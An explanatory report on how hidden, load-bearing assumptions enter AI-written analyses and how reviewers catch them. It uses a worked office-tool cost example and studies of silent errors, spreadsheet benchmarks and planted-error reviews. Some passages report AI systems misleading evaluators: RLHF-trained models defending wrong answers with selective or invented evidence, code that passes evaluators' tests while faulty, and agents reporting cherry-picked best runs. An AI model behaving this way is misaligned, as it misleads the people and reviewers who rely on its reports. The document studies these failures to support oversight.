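# Finding the hidden assumptions in AI-produced estimates, forecasts and data analyses

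## What is a hidden assumption, and when does a result depend on it?

Government Project Delivery's *Glossary*, a UK government reference for people who run projects, describes an assumption as something unknown that people treat as a fact. Every cost estimate, forecast and statistical study contains assumptions. An engineer pricing a bridge has to assume something about the cost of steel in three years' time, and an economist forecasting tax revenue has to assume something about wages. An assumption becomes a problem when a conclusion depends on it and readers don't know about it, so they cannot question it.

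AI systems now carry out such analyses from start to finish. Such a system, or AI analyst, takes a question or a dataset and returns a written report, often with a firm recommendation. The reader who has to decide whether to act on the report seldom has time to rebuild the analysis, so they need to find the few assumptions on which the conclusion depends, including any the report doesn't state.

### An invented example

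In this invented example, an organisation with 10,000 office staff is considering an AI tool that costs $30 million a year. An AI analyst writes a report on the purchase using these inputs: 60% of staff will use the tool, each user will apply it to 20 tasks a week, the tool will save 12 minutes per task, people work 46 weeks a year, and an hour of their time is worth $50.

Twenty tasks at 12 minutes each come to four hours a week, or 184 hours a year. Across 6,000 users, that makes 1,104,000 hours. At $50 an hour, the tool is worth $55.2 million a year. This is $25.2 million more than it costs, and the report recommends buying it.

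The arithmetic is right. But the calculation counts every saved minute as useful work, and it allows no time for checking what the tool produces. The text mentions neither point. Let *u* be the share of the saved time that remains as useful work once people have done their checking. The annual value is then $55.2 million × *u*, and the tool covers its cost only if

55.2 × *u* ≥ 30, which means *u* ≥ 0.543.

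The decision reverses if less than about 54% of the saved time is useful. Spending five and a half minutes checking each task would use up the whole surplus.

A share that low may be realistic, because the gap between headline figures and full workflows can be very large. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, distinguishes a "stopwatch" view of saved time, which covers only how long the assisted task took, from a "ledger" view, which also counts the errors that the work lets through. When OpenAI announced GDPval, its test of AI models on professional tasks, it described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. The GDPval paper also measured a workflow in which an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures. In that workflow, the speedup for GPT-5, a 2025 model, was between 1.12 and 1.39 times. By Lijo's calculation, the review time alone would have capped the speedup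 at 3.6 times, however good the drafts were.

Staff could skip the checking and save the full 12 minutes, but more mistakes would get through. Suppose the tool adds three mistakes per hundred tasks. The surplus of five and a half minutes per task disappears once the average mistake takes someone about three hours to fix.

The recommendation also depends on what people do with the time they save. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a survey in which users estimated both their time savings and the change in their output, and the correlation between the two was 0.008, effectively zero. These are people's own estimates, and a correlation does not show what share of the saved time was useful. Still, the result makes it hard to treat 100% as the default, and a reviewer who finds 50% plausible has enough reason to doubt the recommendation.

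### Two separate properties

An assumption is hidden if an analysis relies on it without stating it, or states it only where a reader is unlikely to look, such as in a code comment. *AssumptionMiner* (2026), a study of code written by language models, similarly uses "implicit assumptions" to mean design choices that were not in the prompt and that the developer is never told about. In its benchmark of 180 pieces of AI-written code, every task had at least two such choices, and the average was 3.8.

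An assumption is load-bearing if replacing it with a plausible alternative would change the conclusion or the decision. The term comes from the planning method that Dewar sets out in *Assumption-Based Planning*. Dewar distinguishes an assumption's importance from its vulnerability. For example, every plan depends on the sun rising tomorrow, but nobody has to worry about it. The word "plausible" excludes such assumptions from the definition because they have no plausible alternative.

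Whether an assumption is hidden has little to do with whether the result depends on it. The report states the 60% adoption figure, and the result depends on it, since at 30% the tool is worth $27.6 million and loses money. The report also states the 46 working weeks, but that figure hardly matters. Each week is worth $1.2 million, so the tool would still pay for itself with 26. Hidden assumptions can also be unimportant. The calculation assumes that people use the tool evenly through the year, which the report does not mention, but only the annual total affects the result, so uneven use with the same total would not change it. Most hidden assumptions are probably like this. Dewar estimates that any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, most of them unstated and most of them either unimportant or safe. A reviewer who tried to list every unstated assumption in a report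 would therefore spend most of the time on ones that don't matter.

Whether an assumption matters also depends on the decision. If the tool cost $5 million instead of $30 million, it would pay for itself with 9% of the saved minutes put to use, and the report's omission of checking time would be only a minor flaw. The break-even share is a quick test for a yes-or-no decision like this one. Ranges and variance calculations are useful when several assumptions vary at once.

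Stating an assumption also helps little if the reader cannot tell whether it matters to the result. *How Far Are We?* (2026) compares AI models with human experts on problems from a mathematical modelling contest. In reviewers' comments on low-scoring work, hidden idealised assumptions turned up at a rate of roughly 11–17%, and unrealistic ones at under 6%. More often, a model stated its assumptions but did not test them, give the conditions under which they hold, or trace their effect on the answer.

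### Where assumptions sit in an analysis

Input values, such as the 12 minutes, are the easiest assumptions to spot because they appear on the page. But the reader may not see where the number came from, and a trial among volunteers who already liked the tool could easily give a higher figure than a trial among all staff.

Structural assumptions are about which factors a model includes and how they combine. Multiplying minutes saved by an hourly wage treats twenty separate savings of 12 minutes as equal to one free half-day, although few people can write a long document in 12-minute gaps. Statistical methods also rely on structural assumptions. Difference-in-differences, for example, compares the change in a group that some measure affected with the change in a group that it did not, and it works only if the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. In *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking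 Claude as a quant analyst*, the research foundation Nesta describes giving Anthropic's model Claude a study to reanalyse with this method. Nesta's own analysts had concluded that the method's core assumptions did not hold for the study. Some of Claude's runs raised concerns, but none reached that conclusion.

Other assumptions are in definitions that use one quantity as a measure of another. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' future costs as a measure of their need for care. Its cost predictions looked accurate for both Black and White patients, but at the same risk score the Black patients were considerably sicker, because spending tracked need differently in the two groups. Estimates of time saved also depend on definitions. From a single experiment covering 246 programming tasks, Lijo derived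 a slowdown of either 19% or 24% for developers who used early-2025 AI tools, depending on which quantity "slowdown" refers to.

The choice of data can also involve an assumption, often that the figures are comparable. Nesta gave Claude administrative spreadsheets in which the reporting method changed partway through the series, and told it to deal with such changes "as appropriate". No run produced a comparable series. About 20% of runs succeeded when the prompt included the year of the change, and all runs succeeded when it included exactly how the definition had changed. The failed runs returned tidy datasets with no sign of the problem. Nesta first ran its tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no improvement with the later Fable 5.

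Independence between factors is harder to see, because it is usually implied by a multiplication and not stated. The office-tool estimate multiplies average tasks by average minutes. Suppose that half the users do 30 tasks a week and save 6 minutes on each, while the other half do 10 tasks and save 18 minutes on each. The averages are still 20 tasks and 12 minutes, but each user now saves three hours a week instead of four, and the tool's value drops from $55.2 million to $41.4 million. That drop alone would not reverse the decision, but it would raise the share of saved time that has to be useful from 54% to 72%.

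An analyst makes a subtler assumption of independence when predicting how people would fare without a programme by training a model only on those who did not receive it. The prediction is sound only if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, selection for the programme was unrelated to how they would have fared without it. Zhang and Coston told AI models to use this procedure on child-welfare, healthcare and employment data, then checked whether the responses named any assumption that the procedure needs. Among correct implementations, 2.4% of the responses from six older models did so, as did 21.1% of those from five models available in September 2026. Even with the newer models, about four in five of these responses gave the reader working code without naming any assumption it depends on.

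Finally, an analysis can leave out a factor. Omitting a quantity from a sum has the same effect as setting it to zero, so leaving out the minutes spent checking amounts to assuming that checking takes no time. Omissions are difficult for a reviewer because there is no figure on the page to question.

### Errors and invented sources

Unlike a plain error, an assumption may turn out to be true. If the AI analyst had multiplied its inputs and got $65.2 million, anyone with a calculator could have shown that the figure was wrong, whatever they believed about office work. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's guidance on analytical quality, makes a related distinction between verification, which means checking whether an analysis is free of errors and meets its specification, and validation, which means checking whether it is fit for its purpose. The office-tool estimate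 could pass verification and still fail validation.

A well-known economics paper contains both faults. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had an average growth rate of −0.1% a year between 1946 and 2009. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, recalculated the average from the working spreadsheet and got 2.2%. One cause of the difference was a formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out five countries. Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged this error, which on its own lowers the average only from 2.2% to 1.9%.

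Two other causes were analytic choices, meaning decisions in an analysis that have more than one defensible option. Reinhart and Rogoff left out several early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand without telling their readers. They also gave each country equal weight, however many years it had spent above the 90% line. Either choice alone again gives 1.9%, but the two together give 0.3%. Much of that drop comes from New Zealand. Without 1946–49, its only high-debt year was 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, and equal weighting made that year count as much as Britain's nineteen. Herndon and colleagues call the weighting arbitrary but concede that there is a case for something like it, because nineteen successive years in one country are not nineteen independent observations. There is no such case for the broken formula, but a reviewer who found only that error would have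 missed most of the distortion.

It is sometimes hard to tell an error from an assumption. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes Panko and Halverson's classification of mistakes into mechanical slips, faulty logic in a formula, and omissions of something that belongs in the model. The first two are clearly errors, but an omission may be an oversight or a deliberate simplification, and the finished document often looks the same in both cases.

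Invented citations are a serious fault, but a reader can detect them by looking up the cited studies. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reports a similar accusation involving as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies. Looking up the sources would not expose the problem in the office-tool report, where every source could be genuine.

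### The reviewer's position

*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that AI can produce a data analysis within moments, but checking whether it is reliable remains slow. How slow depends on the novelty of the work, the evidence available, the reviewer's expertise and the stakes. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) notes that one AI-written research report may contain hundreds of claims, and that a single claim can take hours to verify. At two hours each, two hundred claims would take ten working weeks. The Government Analysis Function sensibly advises matching the effort of checking to the risk and complexity of the analysis, but the reviewer still has to work out where in the document the risk lies.

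Even experts find this difficult. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to judge claims in AI-written reports on questions from their own fields, including some claims whose correct verdict the researchers already knew. Without assistance, the specialists judged 60.8% of this subset correctly.

The researchers could calculate that score because they had an answer key, which a reviewer of a real estimate doesn't have. A manager who receives the office-tool report can check the multiplication and the staff numbers within minutes, but can't look up what share of their saved time 6,000 people will put to use next year.

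## How do hidden assumptions get into AI-written analyses?

In November 2025 the consultancy Deloitte told Wellington City Council in New Zealand that the council employed 330 more people than it should. Deloitte based the figure on the number of full-time employees per 1,000 households, according to RNZ's *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025). Removing the 330 posts would cut the workforce by 18.5% and save 33.9 million New Zealand dollars. The council paid $435,000 for the report. In 2026 the council and its mayor disputed the figure, and the mayor said AI had written much of the report.

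### Four assumptions in one staffing figure

*Mayor*, an article by Wong for New Zealand's Local Democracy Reporting service, lists the faults found in Deloitte's work. Deloitte had counted vacant roles along with current employees, which makes a council look larger than it is. Cutting a vacant role also saves none of the salaries the council is paying. The firm had used three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group, which amounts to assuming that staffing had not changed much since.

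A paper for a council meeting identified two more assumptions. Deloitte had costed every employee at a full-time salary, whatever hours they worked, and had treated roles with "project" in the title as duplicates of one job, which would put a project engineer and a project accountant in the same post. According to the council's paper, the report overstated staffing costs by $21.5 million, and a more accurate count of excess posts was 284. That count did not allow for other assumptions that might be wrong.

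The correction removes 46 of the original 330 posts (14%), so a reader could still argue for large cuts. The benchmark matters more, because the whole excess disappears if Wellington needs about 23% more staff per household than Deloitte's benchmark allows. An excess of 18.5% means the benchmark allowed the city 81.5 posts for every 100 it had, and 18.5 ÷ 81.5 is about 23%. On the day the report was released, the public service union (PSA, 2025) gave reasons why Wellington might need more staff. The city provides social housing and services for homeless people that many other councils don't, and an extra 22,000 people come in each working day. The union had an interest in resisting job cuts and did not calculate how many staff these services need. But correcting the staff list doesn't address its objection that households may not be a fair measure of a council's workload.

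According to the union, Deloitte warned in the fine print that the assumptions needed validating and that nobody should rely on them for decisions. Putting that warning in fine print, under a headline figure of 330, comes close to leaving the assumptions unstated. The council's chief executive did treat the work as provisional. Inside Government's *Wellington City Council releases Deloitte report* (2025) quotes him calling it a "diagnostic snapshot" that the council still had to test.

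The claim that AI wrote "large chunks" of the report comes from the mayor, Andrew Little, who made it in a radio interview but did not say how much or which sections. Nobody has publicly traced any of the errors to AI. The week before the interview, a Deloitte spokesperson said that the firm uses AI-enabled tools "where appropriate", that a human has to sign off all findings, and that the conclusions reflect the firm's professional judgement.

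People can make all four of these mistakes on their own, and AI analysts make similar ones. With an AI analyst, researchers can often find the step where the assumption entered because they have the run record, the stored log of the analyst's code, intermediate results, files and messages.

### The request leaves a gap

People who ask for an analysis rarely specify everything it should cover. A manager who asks whether an office tool is worth $30 million may not mention the time people spend checking its output, so the AI analyst must either raise it or leave it out. Another model might handle this differently, but someone who reads only one report won't see the alternative.

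Zhang and Coston measured how often AI models notice a gap of this kind. In their child-welfare setting, agency staff decide which reports about children to investigate, and they want to know how much danger a child would face if the agency did nothing. The agency can't read this directly from its records, because many of the children received help. Suppose that 100 past cases look alike in the records. Staff investigated 80, and 8 of those children came back to the agency's attention. Staff took no action on the other 20, and 8 of those children also came back. A model trained on all 100 cases predicts a risk of 16%, but the risk without action is 40% if the two groups were otherwise alike. The model's figure estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average recorded outcome *Y* for people with characteristics *X*. The agency needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the average outcome for those people if nobody intervenes.

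The researchers gave 11 models a description of the problem, a data dictionary and ten example rows, and asked for code. When the prompt didn't mention the effect of past decisions, the six older models never corrected for it in the child-welfare and healthcare settings. The five newer ones did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. Corrections were more common in the employment setting, at 20% for the older models and 78% for the newer ones. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption needed to estimate it and the procedure, 99–100% of responses used suitable code. A plain description of the intervention and the intended use was nearly always enough for the newer models. So the newer models could write the right code, and they estimated the wrong target because the request didn't describe the situation.

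Many responses mentioned the problem in the text, but their code didn't account for it. Among the newer models working without guidance, this happened in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. The office-tool report would have the same fault if it noted that checking takes time but still counted all 12 minutes as saved. A reviewer who finds a caveat in the text therefore also has to check whether the calculation accounts for it.

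People who work with an AI system often keep the choices it makes for them. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues at Anthropic, who instructed AI agents to favour randomly assigned options. Expert analysts working with the agents followed these preferences in 86% of choices about outcome measures, comparison methods, target populations and weighting, and in 92% of choices about the outcome measure alone. An analyst's name on a report is therefore weak evidence that the analyst chose its definitions independently.

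### The code runs and the answer is wrong

Once the question is settled, the analyst has to turn it into operations on files, and many wrong operations run without an error message. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent errors" for wrong output that looks normal and comes with no warning. They ran DS-STAR, an AI analyst that repeatedly checks its own plans, on 1,054 tasks from three collections of data-analysis problems. It scored zero on 580. In 405 of those runs, or 38% of all tasks, it delivered a plausible wrong answer without reporting a failure. It failed to deliver a result in only 84.

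In one task, an AI analyst had to put two top-five rankings side by side. Its code did not specify how to pair the rows, so it combined each row of one list with every row of the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. In another case, the code joined two tables and kept only the entries found in both, which dropped a whole year of data. If the next step takes an average, the reader gets a single figure and can't see that a year is missing.

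Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR that exposes some of these mistakes. It records each operation with its inputs and compares the operation with what it has already found in the data. Suppose the code filters a table for the country "United States", but the full list of values in that column contains only "USA" and "Canada". RADAR blocks the operation and returns the list, so the AI analyst can correct the filter. If RADAR has only a preview of the column, it allows the operation, because the missing value might be further down. It also blocks a merge of two multi-row tables unless the code states how to pair the rows or says that every combination is intended.

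With RADAR, silent errors fell from 405 to 289. When the researchers switched off only the checks, there were 377. All these runs used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the counts would differ with another.

The checks reduced some errors much more than others. Among the systems' delivered answers, the share with a wrong transformation, such as a bad merge, was 12.4% for DS-STAR and 3.7% for RADAR. The share with the wrong scope or selection of data was 17.6% for DS-STAR and still 15.6% for RADAR. A bad merge leaves evidence in the data, such as 25 rows where there should be five, but a questionable choice of scope often leaves none. If a council's staff list contains vacant roles, code that counts every row runs correctly, and comparing the code with the file won't show that the vacancies should have been left out, because that depends on what the count is for. Automatic checks of this type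 are worth having, but they remove mostly plain errors, so assumptions make up a larger share of what is left.

### Spreadsheets and their defaults

Assumptions can also go unnoticed in financial models, because a workbook can contain thousands of formulas while most readers look only at the results. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues had more than 20 AI agents build such workbooks from scratch for *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (2026). Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks written by finance experts. Each comes with instructions, input data and questions with known answers, and the hardest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours.

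The best agent passed 16% of the tasks. A pass required every answer to be right and allowed only a few violations of 129 quality criteria, some as minor as the alignment of numbers. The pass rate is therefore a poor measure of how often the figures were correct. On calculation accuracy alone, the agents scored below 60% on tasks of medium difficulty or harder.

Most of the wrong figures came from misread instructions or poor professional judgement. One agent had a schedule with two pay days a month and paid the full monthly salary on each. Another compared actual gross profit, which included other operating income, with a budget figure that excluded that income. Both results would look normal on a summary page. The second error is hard to find even by checking every formula, because each figure is correct under its own definition.

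Software can also supply an assumption that nobody chose. In one task, the agent has to value a company as of 20 July 2027. Poeltl and colleagues point out that Excel's standard function for discounting future cash would give the value as of 31 December 2026, 201 days too early. At a discount rate of 8% a year, that undervalues the company by about 4%. The same task contains a circular calculation, in which the discount rate and the company's value depend on each other. An agent might start with a guess of $60 million for the equity value, calculate $80 million, and stop. The final figure then depends on a guess that it contradicts. The agent should instead repeat the calculation until the value it starts with matches the value it calculates.

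Good workbooks contain error checks, such as a cell that shows whether the balance sheet balances in every period. That check would pass even if the valuation date were wrong, because it tests whether parts of the workbook agree with each other, not whether they match the client's request. Reviewers should also look at how a summary check works, because it will still show "OK" when an individual check fails if someone typed "OK" into the cell or left that check out of the formula.

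The layout of a workbook affects how easily a reader can find an assumption. If a formula contains the number 0.85, someone who reads only the sheet labelled "Assumptions" will miss it. This is one reason the benchmark's criteria forbid typed-in numbers in formulas. Poeltl and colleagues often found deeply nested formulas and timelines fixed to one period in the agents' workbooks. If the timeline is fixed, a reviewer has to rebuild part of the model to see what happens when a project starts a year late.

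### Numbers from the wrong run

An analysis can be sound up to this point and still go wrong when the AI writes up the results. The evidence comes from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent scientific papers. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed an AI judge's integrity checks. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced individual numbers back to the agents' files to check whether such failures were fabrication, as commentators tend to describe them.

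In a hand-labelled sample of 256 numbers from 18 submissions, about four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A paper might, for example, report a standard deviation as a mean. The remaining fifth had no source in the files, although an agent may have computed some of them without saving the result. A reader who sees that method A scored 0.46 and method B scored 0.41 assumes that both figures come from the same test. If one comes from an earlier run with different settings, the comparison is invalid even though both numbers are real.

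A simple search for the number will usually miss a misattribution. In this study, a check that looked for the value anywhere in the agent's files accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers. One paper reported a result of 0.1000 for a method. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to the same number in the files. Its score is

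shared words ÷ √(words in either × words around the number in the paper).

If nine relevant words surround the number and the label in the file has five, with four words appearing in both, there are ten different words in total and the score is 4 ÷ √90, or 0.42. The program then repeats the comparison with ten nearby values, such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 for a reported 0.4583. It certifies the number only if the reported value scores at least 0.12 and higher than all ten nearby values.

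Human annotators agreed with 78 of the program's 85 certifications. But the program certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a missing certificate doesn't indicate a fault. An AI model given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. Both methods need the run record, which the buyer of a report may have to ask for.

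A number from the right experiment can still mislead because of how the agent selected it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe Owen's *InnovationEval* (2026), in which AI agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Owen removed the selection that went beyond the rules. Chance alone can produce such a gain. The best of ten runs that differ only by random variation will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a reader who doesn't know about the other nine will take it for a typical result.

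### Training on approval

Vague requests, software defaults and careless copying can introduce hidden assumptions into any analyst's work. The way developers train AI models may also introduce them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers but can only penalise the faults they notice, and training then makes the model give more of the kinds of answer they rate highly.

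Suppose, as an invented example, that a model produces 100 analyses, of which 60 are right, 20 contain a visible mistake and 20 rest on a false hidden assumption. Raters approve 90% of the first group, 10% of the second and 80% of the third, which gives 54, 2 and 16 approved analyses, or 72 in total. Selecting for approval cuts the share of analyses that are wrong from 40% to 25%, but it raises the share of wrong analyses that rest on a hidden assumption from half to 16 out of 18. Training that favours approved work would shift a model's output in the same way, with fewer errors overall but a larger share of them hidden. A reviewer who judges that output by the number of visible mistakes will trust it too much.

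In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers within a few minutes, before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some answers were about long reading passages and others were solutions to programming problems. The researchers did not instruct the model to mislead anyone, but after training its answers were more convincing without being correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task. On the reading task, the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, it wrote faulty code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests.

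That experiment used models that are now far out of date, and the evaluators had little time. Later results are less clear-cut. In *Into the Unknown*, submissions almost never failed the criteria designed to catch open cheating, such as typing results directly into the code. Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. Among recent systems, OpenAI's Astra 6 passed the integrity checks on 11 of 15 papers, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on four, and Opus 5 on none. These scores should be treated with caution because the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also an OpenAI model. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, it ranked the groups of developers in the same order but passed twice as many papers, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the pass rates.

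None of these later studies varied how the models were trained, so they can't show whether the pursuit of approval caused the faults they found. There is also some evidence against concealment. In Zhang and Coston's experiment, some responses with unsuitable code stated that the code predicted outcomes under past decisions, not outcomes without intervention. An agency that ran the code without reading that note would still rank children by the wrong risk.

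## Do human readers notice errors planted in AI research outputs?

A real analysis doesn't come with a list of its errors, so researchers often test reviewers by planting known errors in a document and counting how many the reviewers report. These studies often use two measures: recall, the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds, and precision, the share of the reviewer's reported errors that are real.

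### Results from before AI

Medical journals tested whether reviewers notice planted errors long before AI systems wrote reports. Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers (*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, 1998). The 221 who replied commented on about two of the eight weaknesses on average. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to that number.

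*What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) tested 607 reviewers on three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, and training had only a small effect. They were best at noticing a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which was spotted by more than 60% of those who recommended rejection and fewer than 40% of the others. This error is close to a false structural assumption, because a trial depends on fair assignment. But the papers described the faulty procedure, so reviewers only had to recognise that it was biased.

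Spreadsheet inspectors did better. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. They found 63% of the errors working alone and 83% in groups of three. If each student had missed errors independently, groups of three would have found about 95% (1 − 0.37³). The shortfall suggests that students tended to miss the same errors, which limits how much a second or third reader adds.

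### Eight reviewers and 36 planted errors

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AI-written research. DiscoveryAgent is an AI analyst that investigates a dataset over many rounds and saves every query, result and version of its code. Its AI reviewers, called audit agents, can search this record and answer a person's questions about it.

For the test, the researchers took a run in which DiscoveryAgent had been learning to predict how mutations affect proteins, and had AI write it up as an academic paper. A language model then proposed 75 alterations that would misrepresent what the code or the logs contained. The researchers threw out those the model had rated easy to find, duplicates, and a few that nobody could have found in the time allowed, such as small changes to a number within its margin of error. They planted the remaining 36.

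Eight participants each had an hour to review the paper as they would for a conference. Four of them, chosen at random, had only the paper and the code, and could search the code for keywords but could not use any AI tool. The other four also had the run record and an AI reviewer attached to it.

| | Paper and code only | With run record and AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
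| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 (4.8%) | 14 of 33 (42.4%) |
| Recall (share of the 36 planted errors) | 0.7% | 9.7% |

The four people without the AI reviewer found one planted error between them. The four with it found 14, but on average they still missed 90% of the 36 errors. Together, the eight people found at most 15 different errors, leaving at least 21 undetected. They missed so many partly because they had only an hour, which allows 100 seconds to find and write up each error.

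The 42.4% is not the assisted group's precision, because an AI-written paper can have faults besides the planted ones, and a finding that matched none of them may still have been correct. But some of the AI reviewer's suggestions were wrong. In one session, it flagged a statistical inconsistency, then withdrew the objection after the participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper.

Groups of four are enough to detect a large effect but too small to show how large it is. If every assisted reviewer found more planted errors than every unassisted one, the probability of that split arising by chance would be 1 in 70, or 1.4%, because there are 70 ways to choose four people out of eight. But the factor of 14 depends on a single match in the unassisted group, and one more would have halved it. The 33 findings in the assisted group come from only four people, so one unusually thorough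 reviewer could account for many of the matches. Everyone read the same paper, and Queen and colleagues describe the study as preliminary.

The assisted group also received two things the other group did not, an AI system and the run record. Some alterations may have contradicted only the logs, which the other group never saw. A third group with an ordinary AI assistant and no run record would have shown how much each contributed.

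The choice of errors is a bigger limitation for hidden assumptions. Every planted error was a false statement about work that DiscoveryAgent had done, so a reviewer could expose it by comparing the paper with the code or the logs. A reviewer who made the same comparison for the office-tool estimate would find no mismatch, because the report multiplies the same figures as the calculation. If the AI analyst never considered the time spent on checking, its log would contain nothing that contradicts the report.

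### The AI reviewer on its own

Queen and colleagues also tested AI reviewers working alone, as later benchmarks have done more widely. They took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's final report on classifying stars of varying brightness and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. The AI reviewer labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers repeated this with five different selections of altered claims.

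They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The score is 1 only if a reviewer finds every altered claim and raises no false alarms. Finding 24 of the 25 with one false alarm gives 0.96. An AI reviewer based on GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 when it had the run record and 0.268 when it had only the report. The lower score is roughly what a reviewer would get for finding four of the 25 with no false alarms.

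The lower score doesn't mean the model judged badly, even though labelling all 50 claims as misrepresented would have scored 0.667. The scoring counted "uncertain" as a failure to detect, but that is often the right answer for someone who can't see the evidence. If a report changes 44% to 59%, either figure would look plausible on the page. Anyone who wants an AI system to check a report should therefore give it the run record as well.

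A run record also has to be well organised. AI reviewers scored lower on the records of two other AI systems. In one of these cases, the altered report raised the share of stars with data in a certain colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six reviews caught the change, because the main summary only pointed to another file for the true figure.

In the other system's record, all three reviews missed the deletion of a warning from the report. The warning was that the same data had been used both to choose the best model and to measure its final performance, which tends to make the result look better than it is. Without it, a reader would assume that the final score came from fresh data. Of the alterations that Queen and colleagues describe, this one comes closest to a hidden assumption. Evidence that the data had been reused was still in the record, but it was scattered across separate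 experiments.

Outside these tests, scientists using the AI reviewers did uncover some real assumptions. In a study of immune cells, DiscoveryAgent had tried to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose as copies of one another, by the first letters of their names, so every gene beginning with "CD" counted as one family. This made no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion. In the same study, one class of genes appeared rich in possible drug targets, but the original analysis had not considered how thoroughly scientists had already studied each gene. Much of the pattern faded once the researchers allowed for this.

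A search of the run record could find the grouping rule, which was in the code, but the missing adjustment was not in the record at all, so someone had to think of it and run a new analysis. The developers chose to report these two successes, and nobody knows how many similar assumptions the scientists and their AI reviewers overlooked.

### A larger trial with the opposite result

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events during 2024. Each team received a published study from economics, political science or psychology, together with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors, and propose two robustness checks, which are extra calculations that test whether a result holds when the method changes.

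Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. In the AI-led teams, ChatGPT did the work, and members were not supposed to read the paper, data or code themselves. The errors were real mistakes by the original researchers. The organisers already knew of errors in two of the studies at each event but had not made them public. They classed an error as major if it could in theory affect the study's claims, for example by distorting one of the main variables.

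| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI assistance gave no measurable advantage on any outcome. After adjusting for differences between events and teams, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted teams found about one fewer major error than teams without AI (95% confidence interval: 0.3 to 1.7 fewer). The gap in minor errors could easily be chance. In later focus groups, members of AI-assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work. But the AI-assisted teams that reproduced the results took 93 minutes on average, compared with 82 for teams without AI, a difference that could also be chance.

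The advantage of working without AI was largest among teams that used the statistics program Stata, and the number of errors found varied widely from team to team. Across all three groups, the average team missed 85% of the known errors, even though most teams had three members and a whole working day.

The teams did much better at proposing robustness checks. All 68 teams in the first two groups suggested at least one good check, defined as clear, feasible, new and relevant to whether the study's method was valid. A robustness check replaces one analytic choice with another, so proposing one is closer to looking for the assumptions a result depends on than proofreading code is. But the scores didn't depend on whether the check would change the result, so a team could get full marks for testing an assumption that had no effect on it.

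### Why the two studies disagree

The AI systems were very different. The teams in 2024 used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both now obsolete, in a chat window and often had to upload files piece by piece. The AI reviewer in the DiscoveryAgent study could search an entire run record by itself. Brodeur and colleagues expected better systems to do better, and described their AI-led teams' performance as a lower bound.

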